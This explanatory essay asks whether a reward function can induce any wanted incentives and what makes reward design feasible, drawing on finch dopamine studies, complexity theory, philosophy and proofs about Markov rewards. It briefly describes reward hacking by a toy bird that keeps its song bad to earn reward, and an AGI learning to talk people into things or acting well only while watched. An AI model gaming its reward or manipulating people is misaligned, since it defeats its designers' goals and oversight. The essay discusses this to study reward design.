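# Can a reward function induce any incentives we want, and what makes reward design feasible?

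## Where does the question come from, and what does it ask?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, a rule called the reward function scores what happened with a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects higher numbers in future. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. The designer, who chooses the reward function, can shape the agent's behaviour only through these numbers, so it matters which behaviours they can produce.

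The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took up that question in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong. One section is titled "Incentive landscapes that can't feasibly be induced by a reward function". An incentive landscape is, roughly, how much an agent stands to gain from each way it could behave, and to induce one is to create it through the choice of reward function. A reader, M. Y. Zuo, asked what "feasibly" meant. Zuo wrote that reward can induce every possible incentive landscape given enough time and energy, though many are beyond the capacity of present human civilisation.

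Byrnes answered with the example of teaching "don't kill all humans" to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He could think of three approaches. The agent could learn by experiencing the reward, but in this case the reward would arrive too late to help. The evaluator, which computes the reward, could understand the agent's plans well enough to penalise any thought that makes the catastrophe more likely. Or someone could find the concept "I will kill all humans" inside the agent and mark it as very bad. None of these seemed feasible to him with currently known techniques.

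So Zuo and Byrnes were mostly not contradicting each other. Zuo's claim is about possible induction, which requires only that some reward function with the wanted effect exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Byrnes's claim is about feasible induction, which also requires that a particular designer could bring the effect about reliably enough with the knowledge and resources they have. Byrnes's starting example, a bird learning to sing, shows how much the two can differ.

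### The vocabulary, with a bird

A young bird divides its hours between practising its song and foraging. Byrnes gives no numbers, so we can suppose that an hour of foraging gives a reward of 0.5. Song quality runs from 0 to 1, starts at 0.1, and rises by 0.01 with each hour of practice.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the current quality of the song. The *actions* are practising and foraging. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "practise until quality reaches 0.8, then forage". The *reward* is the number the reward function assigns to a single step. If the function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, it is a *Markov* reward function.

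An agent that cared only about the next hour would never practise anything, so the theory adds up rewards over time. It usually shrinks the later ones by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t hours away counts γ^t times its face value: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten hours off counts for about a third, and at γ = 0.99 for about nine tenths. The *value* of a policy π in a state s is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

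$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

Foraging forever at γ = 0.99, for example, has a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. A cruder method with a similar effect is to add up the rewards over a fixed number of hours without discounting.

*Training* is the process that changes the policy. In one common form, the learner (the training algorithm together with the agent it changes) keeps a running estimate of the value of each state. After each step it computes a *reward prediction error*,

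$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where s is the state it left and s′ the one it reached. If δ is positive, things went better than the estimate implied, and the algorithm raises the estimate and makes the action more likely next time. A negative δ has the opposite effect. These corrections come only from steps the learner takes. A reward that it never meets changes nothing.

### What the designer might be asking for

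"Incentive landscape" could mean several things. The designer might want one particular policy to come out best, such as practising to 0.8 and then foraging. Or the designer might accept any policy in a set, if a bird that switches at 0.85 is as good as one that switches at 0.8. The most demanding designer has a ranking of all policies in mind, including those nobody wants. It would place, for example, a well-fed bird that cannot sing above a superb singer that has starved.

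An ordering of policies determines which one is best, but many reward functions share the same best policy and rank the rest differently. Learners often stop short of the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies can determine what a designer ends up with. Zuo's phrase "all possible incentive landscapes" covers all of these readings, and the claim could hold under one without holding under the others.

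All of these are facts about a reward function and a world. They are separate from the *learned motive*, which is what the trained agent is disposed to pursue. Alex Turner separated the two in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a drug on the far side of the world would be enormously rewarding. In a textbook calculation that sweeps over every state, the drug's high value spreads backwards one state at a time, until the best policy from anywhere on Earth is to go and get it. Turner argues that the conditions for that calculation do not hold in the real world. A person who has never tried the drug has received no reward from it, so no such reward has pushed them towards it.

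Byrnes makes the same separation, which brings his view closer to Zuo's than a reader would expect from his heading. In a reply to another reader under the post, he wrote that he suspected some possible reward signal could in principle give the agent any motivation compatible with what it already knows. But nobody may be able to calculate that signal, since it might depend on exactly what the agent is thinking at that moment.

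### Why one reward fails the bird

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine being a deity who designs the bird's brain. The brain already has a circuit that scores songs, and the bird chooses its actions partly by reinforcement learning within its lifetime. He then asks what the reward should be.

The obvious choice is to reward quality, so that each hour of practice earns a reward equal to the song's current quality. Over 1,000 hours, practice is then the better choice. The first 90 hours earn about 49 and the remaining 910 earn 1 each, for a total of about 960, against 500 for a bird that only forages. Over 20 hours, foraging is better, earning 10 against about 4 for practice. The two break even at 81 hours or, for a learner that discounts future rewards, at a discount factor of about 0.98 per hour. A more short-sighted learner gives up on singing while it is still bad at it, which is when practice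 matters most.

A far-sighted learner has a different problem. Once it sings perfectly, it gets a reward of 1 for practice and 0.5 for food, so it never forages again. The designer wanted the bird to practice for 70 hours and then forage, but that schedule gives a total reward of about 496 over the 1,000 hours, which is less than the bird would get if it never sang.

Suppose an hour of practice earns a reward of 1 minus the song's quality, so that the worst singers have the most reason to practise. A beginner earns 0.9, easily more than it would by foraging. But the same reward also trains the voice. A bird that improves will practise for 40 hours, until practice earns no more than foraging, and then forage, for a total of about 508. A bird that keeps its song quality at 0.1 collects 900. This reward is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the designer values, and scoring highly on a proxy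 in a way the designer did not want is *reward hacking*.

Byrnes next considers rewarding improvement. Each hour of practice then earns 0.01, and the whole climb from 0.1 to 1 earns 0.9, less than two hours of foraging would. Multiplying this reward by 60 raises it to 0.6 an hour, so the bird practises until it can improve no further and then goes to find food. But a bird that learns half as fast earns only 0.3 an hour and gives up, although it needs more practice. Byrnes objects that slow progress feels unrewarding even when persistence is the right course. A multiplier of 1,000 would keep even a bird that learns ten times slower practising, but it would give the ordinary bird 10 an hour, twenty times the reward for foraging, however hungry it was. Rewarding improvement can therefore work if the designer knows in advance how fast the learner will learn.

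A single reward function can also make this toy bird behave correctly, if the designer may change the reward for food. The bird gets 1 for each hour of practice while quality is below 0.8, 1 for each hour of foraging once it is above, and nothing for the wrong choice. It also gets an hourly bonus of 0.05 times the current quality. The bird now loses some of the bonus if its song stays bad, and it loses more reward by practising past 0.8 than it gains from the bonus. Zuo is therefore right about this case. But the designer had to know when the bird should practise and when it should forage before writing the reward, and an hour's improvement in the song changes the hourly reward by only 0.0005, which is a weak signal for learning to sing.

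Byrnes considers more drastic options. The deity could tie reward to the abstract thought "I want to be able to sing well", but he doubts that most birds can think it, and he sees no way for genes to locate the thought in the brain of a bird that can. The deity could rewrite the bird's memories of practice to make them more pleasant, but nobody can foresee the side effects. Or it could give up on learning from reward within a lifetime, but he thinks such learning is too useful to lose.

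His own solution is to give separate rewards to the part of the brain that controls the voice and the part that decides how to spend each hour. The vocal part is rewarded for good song. The scheduling part is rewarded for practising while the song is bad, say at 2.5 times the shortfall from perfect. The reward for practice then starts at 2.25 an hour and falls to 0.5, the same as the reward for food, when quality reaches 0.8 after 70 hours. If the song later gets worse, the reward for practice rises again. The scheduling part would gain from bad singing, but it does not control the voice, and the part that does would gain nothing.

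Separate signals also have a drawback, which Byrnes acknowledges. Parts of an agent that pursue different rewards may start to trick or tamper with each other. This hardly matters in the bird, because neither part is clever enough to try.

### What real finches show

Byrnes says that evolution found exactly this solution, and he cites neuroscience as evidence. The evidence is good for the voice signal but much weaker for the scheduling signal.

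The review chapter *Dopamine for performance evaluation* describes how a young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, often his father, and then spends a couple of months learning to copy it. He isn't given food for singing it well, so he has to build his own reward function, an internal standard for judging each attempt. *Correctness is its own reward* sets out to explain how he does this. The deity's ready-made song-scoring circuit replaces this step.

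The paper that Byrnes cites, Fee and Goldberg's *A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird* (2011), proposes how the score might change the song. In their hypothesis, one circuit adds small random variations to the song from one attempt to the next. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select and learn movements, would receive an internally computed reward signal through the chemical messenger dopamine and use it to bias the variations towards the better attempts. Other connections would gradually make the change permanent. In the terms used above, dopamine carries the reward prediction error. This was a working hypothesis in 2011, and later experiments have supported it. In *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons while they distorted what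 singing finches heard of themselves, and found that the neurons signalled errors in the song.

More recent work measured the signal during learning. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds* (2025) reports a study by Richard Mooney, Jiaxuan Qi, John Pearson and their colleagues. They used a machine learning model to score thousands of practice attempts by young finches, and measured dopamine release in the basal ganglia as the birds sang. The release tracked song quality from one attempt to the next. In Nautilus's *What Birdsong Says About Motivation*, Vikram Gadagkar of Columbia University, who took no part in the study, called its findings strong and said they echoed his own team's, in which dopamine release guided particular adjustments such as changes of pitch.

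All of this concerns how the bird sings. Byrnes also claims that a separate signal makes practice more attractive the worse the song is, but these experiments did not measure such a signal. The nearest evidence comes from Xiao and Roberts's *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026). They used light to suppress dopamine release in the song region of 17 adult males, for a tenth of a second at a time. In ten birds, the pulse came near the beginning or end of the motif, the phrase of about a second that a finch repeats. In the other seven, it came in the middle. Over the following days, the song deteriorated in seven of the ten birds with pulses near the beginning or end, but in only one of those with pulses in the middle. Some birds lost nearly every syllable they had learned. Yet the affected birds sang as often as before, and in bouts of the same length.

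So the upkeep of the song and the drive to sing can be separated, as they would have to be if different signals governed them. This result falls well short of establishing Byrnes's scheduling signal. The birds were adults with finished songs, the groups were small (the difference between them has a one-sided p-value of 0.036), and the experiment does not show what sets the amount of singing. If adults were still rewarded for singing badly, we would also expect birds to sing more as their songs deteriorated, but they did not.

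### The claim Byrnes was answering

The title of Byrnes's post reverses that of *Reward is enough* (2021), a paper by four DeepMind researchers, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. Their hypothesis, as quoted in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), is that "the generic objective of maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour" that shows most if not all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. Perception, language and social skill would emerge because each helps to get reward. They argue that in a rich enough environment, even an agent with a reward as simple as one for collecting pebbles would need a great many abilities to do it well. They gave no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how much experience a learner would need.

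Their hypothesis is about abilities, but a designer who wants a particular incentive landscape needs more than an able agent, since an agent that is superb at collecting pebbles may be of no use to anyone. Byrnes made a different objection, that the paper did not make clear which learning process it meant. He thinks the claim is trivially true of evolution, an outer loop in which each animal is a trial and reproductive success is the reward, because evolution did produce perception and language. But he thinks it is mostly false of the dopamine-driven learning that animals do within a lifetime.

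His second case study shows why. It describes a brain in which one signal, "make this bad thing less likely", trains everything. Ned, who has this brain, is camping in the outback when he hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The training makes him less keen to camp there again, as intended, but also less inclined to open his eyes at a scuttling sound and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. All three changes reduce the bad signal. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this problem by training low-level perception on prediction instead of reward, and by preventing the circuits that compute the reward from learning. He expects AGI to need a similar division. For instance, an agent that designs solar panels should have one reward for the designs and a separate one for being honest with people about them, or it may learn to talk people into whatever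 helps its design work.

Defenders of the paper could answer that a brain with several training signals is still a reinforcement learner, only a more sophisticated one. Byrnes anticipated this reply and largely accepted it, though he had not read the paper that way. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a formal response by other researchers, goes further. It disputes that a reward can be a single number, for animals or machines, and argues for agents that explicitly maximise several objectives.

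The debate has continued since, and now centres on the choice of reward. Silver and Sutton later proposed a reward function that combines measurements from the world and adapts to user feedback, so that people could correct it when it went wrong. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes replied that the plan would not work.

His distinction between evolution and lifetime learning also bears on Zuo's phrase "with sufficient time and energy". Evolution's reward, descendants, is about as simple as a reward can be, and over many millions of years it produced a bird that both sings and eats. In that sense a single reward was enough, but evolution had no time limit and could continue after losing almost every bird. A designer who has to choose the reward for one learner has only that learner and one lifetime to work with.

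## What can "feasible" mean in reward design?

Byrnes explained "feasibly" with an example, and Zuo did not explain "sufficient time and energy". Other fields have worked out stricter notions of feasibility. Complexity theorists ask how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, philosophers ask how likely someone is to succeed if they try, and economists ask whether anyone can pay for an incentive that would work.

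### How fast the cost grows

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory computations need. In the mid-1960s, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed what is still the field's usual standard for feasibility. A problem is feasible if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. An algorithm whose steps grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ, is too slow. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that Cobham started from axioms that feasible functions ought to satisfy (for example, if f and g are feasible, so is f(g(x))), without mentioning machines or time limits. The smallest class of functions that satisfies these axioms turned out to be exactly the functions a computer can compute in polynomial time.

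Suppose a designer has to decide, for each of n situations, whether to reward the agent. That gives 2ⁿ possible reward functions. The table compares the time a computer needs to test all of them, at a million a second, with the time it needs for a method that takes only n³ steps, at a million steps a second.

| Situations (n) | Testing all 2ⁿ candidates | A method with n³ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 second | 0.008 seconds |
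| 50 | 36 years | 0.13 seconds |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁶ years | 1 second |

The time at the bottom of the middle column is about three million times the age of the universe. More energy would hardly help, because a computer a billion times faster could handle only 30 more situations in the same time. Aaronson gives a similar example from mathematics, in which a computer looks for a proof of up to 1,000 symbols by checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The search would succeed given enough time, but the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before it finished.

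A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions without being hard to solve. A bird with two possible actions in each of n states has 2ⁿ policies, yet standard methods find the best one for a given Markov reward function in time polynomial in n, because they work with the values of individual states instead of comparing whole policies one by one. But the number of states can itself be exponential in the number of facts that describe a state. A robot whose situation consists of 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states. Anyone who calls reward design feasible or infeasible in this sense therefore has to specify what n counts.

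Game theory has a close parallel to Zuo's claim. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, with later improvements by Chen and Deng, showed that finding one is probably infeasible even for two players, because a fast method would also solve a class of search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. As Aaronson points out, an equilibrium always exists, so all the difficulty lies in finding it. Similarly, a proof that a suitable reward function always exists could leave a designer with no feasible way to find one.

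Aaronson lists several weaknesses of the polynomial standard. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but it needs only about 22,000 steps at n = 1 billion. One that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but impractical even at n = 2. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10⁶⁰ steps, which still counts as polynomial because the board's size is fixed. The theory also rests on unproved conjectures, and its best-known results concern the hardest inputs, which may be rare in practice. Aaronson replies that absurd cases like 1.00000001ⁿ seldom turn up, and that theorists now also study how hard problems are on average.

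His reply is reasonable for computer science in general, but the chessboard objection is stronger in reward design. A designer usually has one agent and one world, so n is fixed. Trying every reward function for 20 situations is feasible in any ordinary sense, although the method is exponential. A polynomial method with n¹⁰ steps would take three million years at n = 100. The theory is a good guide to what happens as agents and environments get more complicated, but not to whether a given designer will finish.

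### Who is trying, and with what

Philosophers came to feasibility through ethics. If people ought to do only what they can do, it matters what "can" means. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) propose that an action is feasible if it has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". They consider mere possibility too weak a standard, because no law of logic or physics stops a person with no medical training from carrying out a delicate brain operation correctly, even though that person would fail if they tried. They also reject likelihood, because a father who is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game would still succeed in going if he tried.

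For reward design, the relevant quantity is then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent behaves as wanted} \mid \text{this designer tries, now, with these means}).$$

This makes feasibility a matter of degree, as it often is in ordinary speech. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood gives the example of Australia closing its offshore centres for asylum seekers, which we may judge more feasible this year than this week. Feasibility also becomes relative to whoever is acting. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith describe a feasible state of affairs as, roughly, one that "we could actually bring about", and what is feasible can change with who "we" are.

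Something feasible can also become infeasible. Brennan and Southwood discuss a case from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which Adams promises to meet Brown at six but goes to a five o'clock film 65 minutes from the meeting place. Until 4.55 he can still keep his promise, but after that he can't, however hard he tries. Similarly, a designer may be able to correct a reward function only until the agent does something irreversible.

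Southwood and Wiens (2016), in *"Actual" does not imply "feasible"*, argue that people sometimes do things that were never feasible for them because they succeed by a fluke, such as hitting the bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded. So a designer who guesses a reward function and happens to get a well-behaved agent has not shown that the method works. But repetition can make success reliable. If one training run in a hundred goes well, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one good agent. This only helps if the designer can recognise the good agent and the failures do no lasting harm.

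Southwood later rejected the definition he had proposed with Brennan. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* (2022), he imagines Alarice, a concert pianist with a pathological aversion to *Chopsticks*. She would certainly succeed if she tried to play it, but she cannot bring herself to try. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) call this the problem of volitional incapacity. The 2007 definition implies that it is feasible for Alarice to play *Chopsticks*. Southwood thinks this is plainly wrong, though some philosophers accept it.

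Many learners resemble Alarice, though few designers do. A learner may never attempt the action that would earn the reward, like the person in Turner's example who has never tried the drug. If we asked only how well the learner would do if it tried, we would miss one of the main ways training fails.

Southwood now holds that judgements of feasibility serve to pick out the actions worth deliberating about, those where a decision could reliably settle what happens. On this view, a behaviour that no available technique produces is not an option for the designer, however desirable it is. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, agrees that feasibility has this use but argues that it has others, such as comparing options, predicting outcomes and allocating blame. This seems true of reward design too, since Byrnes was ruling approaches out, but a designer with two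 imperfect reward functions wants to know which is more likely to work.

### What the incentive costs

Economists who study contracts treat cost as one reason a payment scheme might exist in theory but be unusable in practice. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to do something, but can base pay only on what she observes. An action is *implementable* if some payment scheme makes it the agent's best choice. It is *affordable* if such a scheme fits the principal's budget.

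A warehouse owner wants her night guard to patrol, which takes effort that he values at £50 a night. She cannot see whether he patrols, only whether thieves have broken in, which happens on 1% of nights if he patrols and 2% if he sleeps. She cannot fine him, but she can pay a bonus for each night without a theft. Patrolling raises his chance of getting the bonus by one percentage point, so the bonus has to be at least £5,000 to make up for his effort. She would pay it on 99 nights out of 100, at an average cost of £4,950 a night. If each theft costs her £100,000, his patrols save her only £1,000 a night. Patrolling is therefore implementable, but the bonus would cost her more than it saved. If thieves came equally often whether he patrolled or slept, no bonus for theft-free nights would get him to patrol. If she had a camera that recorded his patrols, she could pay him £50 for each one.

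A reward designer can type 5,000 as easily as 50. What costs money is the equivalent of the camera, meaning the people, instruments and computers that find out what the agent did. Large rewards do not make up for poor observation. The owner can tell her guard the terms of his contract, but a reinforcement learner has to discover them from the rewards it receives. To tell a theft rate of 1% from one of 2% by experience, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it would need about 2,300 nights of patrolling and as many of sleeping. Multiplying the bonus by ten would not reduce the number of nights, because the random variation in the reward would also grow tenfold.

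Stemplowska (2020) proposes a philosophical version of the economists' idea in *The incentives account of feasibility*. In her account, an action is feasible for someone if some incentive would make them likely to perform it successfully. The incentive has to be conceptually possible, but it need not be "available to be offered", as she writes in a passage that Carey quotes. This is close to Zuo's claim. Her definition suits her purpose, which is to decide what we can demand of the person who would receive the incentive. But a designer has to offer the incentive, so one that nobody can offer is no use to them.

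### Whose time is "enough time"?

Zuo did not specify whose time has to be sufficient. It could be the time the designer spends looking for a reward function, the time the learner spends training, or the time left before a mistake becomes irreversible.

The designer's search can in principle go on for decades without harming anyone. But designers often test a reward function by training an agent on it, so each candidate adds a training run to the search. If each run takes a week, trying 1,000 candidates one after another takes 19 years.

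More training helps only if it can happen before a deadline, such as the agent's death. Suppose the toy bird from earlier, which needs 70 hours of practice to bring its song from 0.1 to 0.8, starves after 24 hours without food. If its reward function makes it practise for 70 hours before foraging, it will die when its song has reached 0.34, even if 1,000 hours of training are available. A designer who spent more time could have written a reward that alternates practice with meals, but only before the bird starved.

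Byrnes's example of an AGI that kills all humans has the same structure, since the penalty would come too late to affect any training. More time could help only if the designer had it beforehand, for instance to invent a way of recognising dangerous plans. Byrnes did not deny that someone might invent one. He and Zuo both judged feasibility by present means, as the philosopher David Wiens also does. In a definition that Southwood quotes, Wiens requires a feasible outcome to be possible given "our current stock of all-purpose resources", which include technology, institutions and money.

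Byrnes and Zuo still differ in whose means they had in mind. Byrnes was thinking of what someone building an AGI would know how to do, whereas Zuo referred to a whole civilisation, which can do more than any one designer but does not act as a single agent. Southwood notes that even if every member of a group could do their part, they might not be able to work together in the way success requires. So Zuo could be right that humanity has the means to induce some landscape, even if no actual designer can use them.

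### Five conditions

These accounts suggest five conditions that must hold for a designer to feasibly induce a behaviour, though none of them offers a checklist for reward design.

1. A reward function exists that has the wanted effect. This is Zuo's claim, and it depends on the world and on what the reward function may take into account. Nobody's skill or budget comes into it.
2. The designer can find that reward function and afford it. The warehouse owner has no trouble finding hers, but without a camera it costs more than it saves.
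3. The learner reaches the behaviour in the training available. Alarice would fail here, and so does a short-sighted bird that gives up singing while it is still bad at it.
4. The behaviour holds outside training. A guard might patrol every night while the camera is running and go back to sleep when the owner takes it down.
5. The evaluator can compute the reward, and can do so while the number is still of use. An evaluator that penalises dangerous plans has to understand those plans before the agent carries them out.

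A designer would meet these conditions in a different order, since the evaluator has to produce rewards before the learner can train on them. All of them except the existence of a reward function are matters of degree, and shortfalls compound. If a suitable reward function exists and each of the other four conditions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the designer succeeds about 66% of the time. At 70% each, the designer succeeds about 24% of the time. Making one condition easier to meet can make others harder. The warehouse owner can save the price of a camera by rewarding theft-free nights, but she then has to offer £5,000 instead of £50, and a guard who learned only from experience would need years to notice the difference.

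## Does a suitable reward function always exist?

A suitable reward function always exists if the designer wants one particular policy to be best and that policy picks a single action in each state. If the designer wants several policies to tie for best, or cares how all the other policies rank, sometimes no Markov reward function is suitable. For some rankings, no single reward function of any kind is suitable.

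### Paying for the right action

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prove the positive result in an appendix. Call the wanted policy π and let the reward be

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows π gets a total of 0, the most any agent can get. An agent that departs from π at step t loses γ^t, so its total is negative. π is therefore the best policy, whatever behaviour it prescribes. The proof applies equally to a bird that practises until its song is good enough and to one that practises only when its song's quality, as a percentage, is a prime number.

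We could also give a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, instead of penalizing wrong actions. If the task never ends, the two versions rank policies identically, because the second adds 1 to the reward at every step. If the task can end, the rankings may differ. Suppose a robot is standing at the exit of a building it should leave, and leaving ends the task. Leaving gives a reward of 1. But the robot could also step back for a reward of 0, return to the exit for a reward of 1, since returning is the right action from there, and repeat this forever. With γ = 0.9, this loop has a return of about 4.7, so the best policy is never to leave. If wrong actions are penalized instead, the best policy is to leave at once.

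A Markov reward can make a policy the only best one only if that policy is deterministic. For example, Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. The expected total reward of a random choice is an average over the actions it picks from, so if the random choice is best, always playing rock is just as good.

### Paying for a whole history

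Some behaviour depends on more than the current state. A night guard might have to vary his route, so that the correct turn at a corridor depends on where he went on previous nights. The designer can extend the same reward to such cases by letting it depend on the whole history so far. The reward is then 0 if the action is correct given that history, and −1 otherwise.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a more general version. Suppose the designer can give every possible history h a score u(h), and judges a gamble between histories by its average score. Each step then earns the change it makes to the score:

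$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where h·t is the history h followed by the step t. If the score starts at 0 and stands at 3 after one hour, 2 after two and 7 after three, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. An agent that maximises its expected total, without discounting, therefore maximises the designer's expected score as well.

This is the existence result closest to Zuo's claim that reward can induce every landscape. But Bowling and colleagues warn that the reward may require a complete memory of the past, and that an agent or outside observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

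### Paying for a set of probabilities

Developers of language models often train them with a penalty for straying from a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training. The policy π here gives a probability to each possible answer y. If π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty, the learner tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right].$$

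Suppose the designer wants the model to give each answer with some target probability p(y), and chooses the reward

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The reference model then cancels out, and the learner's objective becomes

$$-\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} \right].$$

The expectation here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise, so the target is the only optimal policy.

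This method can produce deliberate randomness. If the reference model plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and β is 1, then a reward of log(2/3) ≈ −0.41 for rock and log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 for the other two makes playing all three equally often the only best policy. The penalty makes this possible because, unlike an ordinary reward function, it depends on the policy's own probabilities.

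The reference model must give some probability to every answer that the target uses. If it gives an answer zero probability, the penalty for using that answer is infinite and no finite reward can outweigh it. Very small probabilities are not a problem in theory. A reward of about 28β is enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a trillion to 99%, although a learner that has to find the answer by chance may never find it.

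All three constructions assume that the designer already knows the wanted behaviour, as the right action in every situation, a score for every history or a probability for every answer. A designer who knew the best move in every chess position could reward those moves, but could also program them in directly. People train chess programs by reinforcement learning because they can recognise a win without knowing the best move in each position.

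### When two policies should tie

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked what happens when the designer wants something other than a single best policy. Their central example has two states and two actions, which we can picture as a left and a right room, each with buttons 1 and 2. The agent alternates between the rooms whichever button it presses. The designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms, so "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" are both acceptable, and "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" are not.

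A Markov reward function can pay a different amount for each button in each room. Call these amounts L₁ and L₂ on the left and R₁ and R₂ on the right. If the agent starts on the left and γ is 0.9, its visits to the left room have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … ≈ 5.26, and its visits to the right room have a total weight of about 4.74. The four policies are then worth

$$\begin{aligned}
V_{12} &= 5.26\,L_1 + 4.74\,R_2 \\
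V_{21} &= 5.26\,L_2 + 4.74\,R_1 \\
V_{11} &= 5.26\,L_1 + 4.74\,R_1 \\
V_{22} &= 5.26\,L_2 + 4.74\,R_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines add up to the same total as the last two. If "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" are both best, with value V\*, then "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" together are worth 2V\*. Neither can be worth more than V\*, so each is worth exactly V\*, and all four policies tie. The designer also fails if the two acceptable policies may differ in value and only have to beat both unacceptable ones, because the first two lines would then have to add up to more than the last two. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the way the agent moves between the states does not solve the problem.

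Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be the complete set of best policies if and only if the designer can describe it by listing the permitted actions for each state separately. The two policies the designer wanted can't be described this way, because a list that permits both buttons in both rooms allows all four policies, and any shorter list excludes at least one of the two.

The main theorem of Abel and colleagues covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (fixed-length sequences of states and actions). For each kind, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward function captures. Some of the counterexamples are less interesting than the two rooms. For instance, a designer might prefer one policy to another that differs only in a state the agent never visits. No reward can separate the two policies,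 but the agent behaves identically under both.

A theorem about "at least one" task doesn't show how common such tasks are, so Abel and colleagues also ran an experiment. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions, and checked by computer whether a suitable reward function existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike, and was higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others instead of all tying for first place. They caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they used.

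The rule about permitted actions shows that the share can be low. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies, which form 3,240 pairs. If every policy visits every state, a pair can be exactly the set of best policies only when its members differ in a single state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%. But hardly anyone would want a random pair of policies. A list of permitted actions can express many real instructions, such as "do this here, and either of these there". The failures matter for instructions that link one situation to another, such as "be consistent", "take turns" or "do this once".

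### Giving the agent a memory

Abel and colleagues point out that no Markov reward can express the instruction "keep moving in one direction" on a grid if the state is only the agent's position. The reward would have to make "always left", "always up", "always right" and "always down" better than every other policy. But a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others would still take a best action in every square, so it would be equally good.

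The fix is to include the agent's last move in the state and subtract 1 from the reward for each change of direction. The first move has no penalty, and after that the best policy is to keep moving in the same direction. In the two rooms, the state would include the last button the agent pressed, and the agent would lose 1 for pressing it again. The difficulty came from the state, which left out a fact the tasks depended on, and not from using reward.

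Remembering one move turns a grid of 100 squares into only about 400 states. But a task that depended on the exact sequence of the last ten moves would need 100 × 4¹⁰ states, or about 105 million. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards. Often the agent can remember a summary instead. Skalse and Abate mention *reward machines*, proposed by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues, which attach a simple automaton to the reward function. For example, the automaton could record whether a robot has delivered the post and ignore the route it took.

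The evaluator could also have a memory when the agent has none. In the two rooms, it could still penalize the agent for repeating a button, and the four policies would rank correctly. But the usual learning methods keep one estimate of value for each state, and they may go wrong if pressing the same button in the same room brings a penalty of 0 one time and 1 the next.

### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

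In 2004 Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, whereas *Reward is enough* makes a claim about abilities.

Bowling and colleagues investigate exactly when the hypothesis is true. They start with a designer's preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories with known odds. A Markov reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

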